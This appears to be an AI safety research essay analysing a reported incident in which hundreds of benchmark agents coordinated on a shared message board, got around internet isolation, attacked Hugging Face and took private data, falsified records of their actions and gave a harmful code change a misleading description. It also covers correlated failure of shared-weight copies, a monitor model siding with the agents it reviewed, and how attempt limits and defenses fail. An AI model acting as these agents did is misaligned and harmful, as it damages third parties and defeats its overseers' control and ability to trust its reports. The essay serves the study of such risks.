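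An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. One of them started the main message board on July 8. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They reached private data before Hugging Face locked them out.

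Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them. They already knew how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a second check would disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such check, so the attackers could have earned full marks by submitting those answers. An agent that tries to adapt to a defense can therefore do serious harm even when it is wrong about the defense.

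Many agents wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. In another case, ethical objections kept the agents from trying to manipulate a person into giving them access.

### One traitor or most of the team?

METR counted 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them (at least 480) quickly joined in. BATPAL assumes at most one traitor in a team, and Byzantine agreement among 533 agents can tolerate no more than 177. The few agents that objected would also have lost a vote on whether to go ahead.

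The 90% figure is not an estimate of how many copies of a model would betray a team. Agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat, and most agents OpenAI launched never used it. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed requests from the board.

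The agents were also loyal to one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some sacrificed their own chances of completing a task to gather information for the rest. It was as if A, B and C had all worked together against the company that owned the warehouse. A defense that teaches robots to look for the odd one out would be useless there, or might even lead them to exclude the one robot that objected.

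This loyalty weakens the reassuring idea that fitness-seeking copies share no common goal, because an agent that cared only about its own reward would not give up its score for the others. Schoen, who has studied reward-seeking in earlier models, points out that newer models have presumably trained alongside other agents. Schoen thinks the most important thing to investigate about the incident is the cases where agents didn't act like lone reward-seekers.

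### What the incident leaves open about deception

The agents did try to deceive an automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

Agents deceived people much less often. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a search for such cases, a typical example of the worst was an agent that gave a harmful code change a misleading description. Most agents also reasoned openly about what they were doing, which a traitor hiding its goal would avoid if it expected anyone to read its reasoning.

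The incident is therefore good evidence that many agents can work together against their developer's wishes, but weak evidence about whether an agent would hide a hostile goal from its team for weeks. It also did not test adversarial training, since no team had trained to resist these agents. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

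### When teammates share weights

Many defenses become safer as a team grows, provided its members fail independently. Suppose a team of four can withstand one traitor, and each member has a 1% chance of betraying it. If those chances are independent, the probability of two or more traitors is about 0.06%. If the members are identical copies and anything that makes one betray the team makes them all betray it, the probability is 1%, about 17 times as high. Even if only a tenth of each member's risk comes from a shared cause, the probability is about 0.15%, two and a half times as high as with independent members.

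*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the extreme case by assuming that every copy of an agent faces the same situation, so running more copies does not reduce the risk that all of them choose the wrong action. Real agents see different tasks and messages, and they choose their actions partly at random. In July, one agent refused to join an attack that hundreds of others had joined.

Agents may not fail independently just because they run on different models. Two models took part in the July attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Communication can also make agents fail in similar ways, because one agent's discovery can give hundreds of others a reason to change course.

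The same problem affects an AI monitor. The July records were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and it didn't make clear that the misleading code change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out.

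Shared weights also help defenders. Anything a developer learns by examining one copy probably applies to the others, and retraining the model can change them all. A developer who catches one copy can also reasonably suspend every copy, which would be hard to justify if the agents had nothing in common.

### Stronger attackers and costly first failures

In Go, the attackers beat KataGo even though they were far worse at ordinary play. A future misaligned agent might be more capable than its teammates in every respect. The experiments provide little evidence about that case, but they give no reason to expect defense to be easier, since a stronger attacker could use the weak attackers' tricks as well as others that the weak attackers could never have found.

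A future misaligned AI agent would also have more actions to choose from than a traitor in StarCraft. The July agents' tasks involved attacking one assigned program, but they ended up attacking another company. A defense trained only against saboteurs inside the benchmark would not have encountered this kind of attack in training.

Agents can do damage too quickly for a patch to help. Early on July 11, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents had joined the attack by midday, and by early the next morning they had compromised much more of the company's infrastructure. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

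### Limits on attempts and access

A real traitor may have far fewer chances to practice than the attackers in these experiments. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the defender catches a failed attempt with probability c and then shuts the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, its chance of eventually succeeding is

s / (s + (1 − s)c)

The lower of CoDeL's two results against adaptive attacks is an 8.1% attack success rate. At that rate, an attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught has a 47% chance of succeeding if the defender catches a tenth of failed attempts, 15% if it catches half and 9% if it catches nine tenths. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't improve between attempts. A capable one probably would, and a defense that misses many failed attempts gives it more practice.

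The limit has to apply to all the copies together. If ten copies each have an independent 15% chance of succeeding, and catching one doesn't stop the others, at least one succeeds about 80% of the time. If the copies take turns and the defender suspends them all after catching one, the chance that any succeeds stays at 15%.

Copies can also pool what they learn. Each of the July agents could submit only once, and submitting ended its run, so no agent could learn from the scorer's response and try again. But some submitted early and arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others, which let the group learn by trial and error despite the limit. One such attempt revealed part of how the scoring program ran.

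A misaligned agent usually has no frozen copy of its defender to practice on, though it could get one if the defender is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If the agent's teammates are copies of itself, it may also be able to predict their reactions by considering how it would react. None of these experiments tests this, but METR noticed that the July agents often understood one another's terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models.

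Access limits work only if they hold everywhere. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Revoking access later ended the remaining attacks on Hugging Face, but by then the agents had already taken data.

Defenders can also update their defenses, but an update may remove the route an agent used without changing its tendency to look for another. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the shared repository, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the afternoon of July 8 new agents were exchanging messages again.

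### Inspecting and retraining the agent

AI developers can try to read a suspected traitor's reasoning and change its goals directly, which a human organization can't do with its members. OpenAI's planned response to the incident includes monitoring its models' reasoning, further alignment training and audits. If this training works, a team is less likely to contain a traitor, so it depends less on being able to withstand one.

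Some good behavior does generalize. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that training models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits improved their results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is some of the best evidence that models learn more from safety training than the specific cases it contains. However, a model could also do well on benchmarks by recognizing tests and behaving well only during them.

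Hu and colleagues tried to avoid teaching evasion by directing what a model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This can prevent cheating that the monitor missed as well as cheating it caught. So far they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research now puts less weight on evaluating existing models because such evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Instead, it studies how training shapes behavior.

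### Does varied training help the defender or the attacker?

Training can make a trait more common without ever rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's attempts show a trait, and training gives them a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. In a small experiment where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer.

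Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. Variety may be one such pressure. The blog post *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. If 1,000 rounds of training cover ten environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 rounds of reinforcement. With a hundred environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere can get all 1,000 in both cases.

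In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. A reader's comment on the post adds that learning in one environment has to carry over to the others. KataGo's trouble with rings shows that it often carries over less than one would hope.

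None of this work is about adversarial teammates, so applying it to them is an inference. Varied training should lead a defender to learn general checks rather than narrow rules. If robots A and B trained in many warehouses with many kinds of traitor, a rule about dropped loads would help in only a few warehouses, while comparing each robot's deliveries with its expected deliveries would help in most. This fits the evidence that varied opponents prepare a defender better than many similar ones.

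A misaligned agent could benefit in the same way. Working out what an evaluator measures and then satisfying it is useful in almost any training task, and an agent that had learned to do this could also use it against a team's defenses. Varied training could even teach the defenders the wrong strategy. If the designers reward A and B for catching planted traitors, the strategy that works across all the training tasks might be to guess what the designers planted, which wouldn't help against a traitor they didn't plant.

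Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage probably depends on whose training is more varied. Developers already train general-purpose agents on a wide range of tasks, whereas most of the defenses in these experiments were trained against a handful of attackers in one game. If that difference persists, more varied training may help future misaligned agents more than the teams defending against them.
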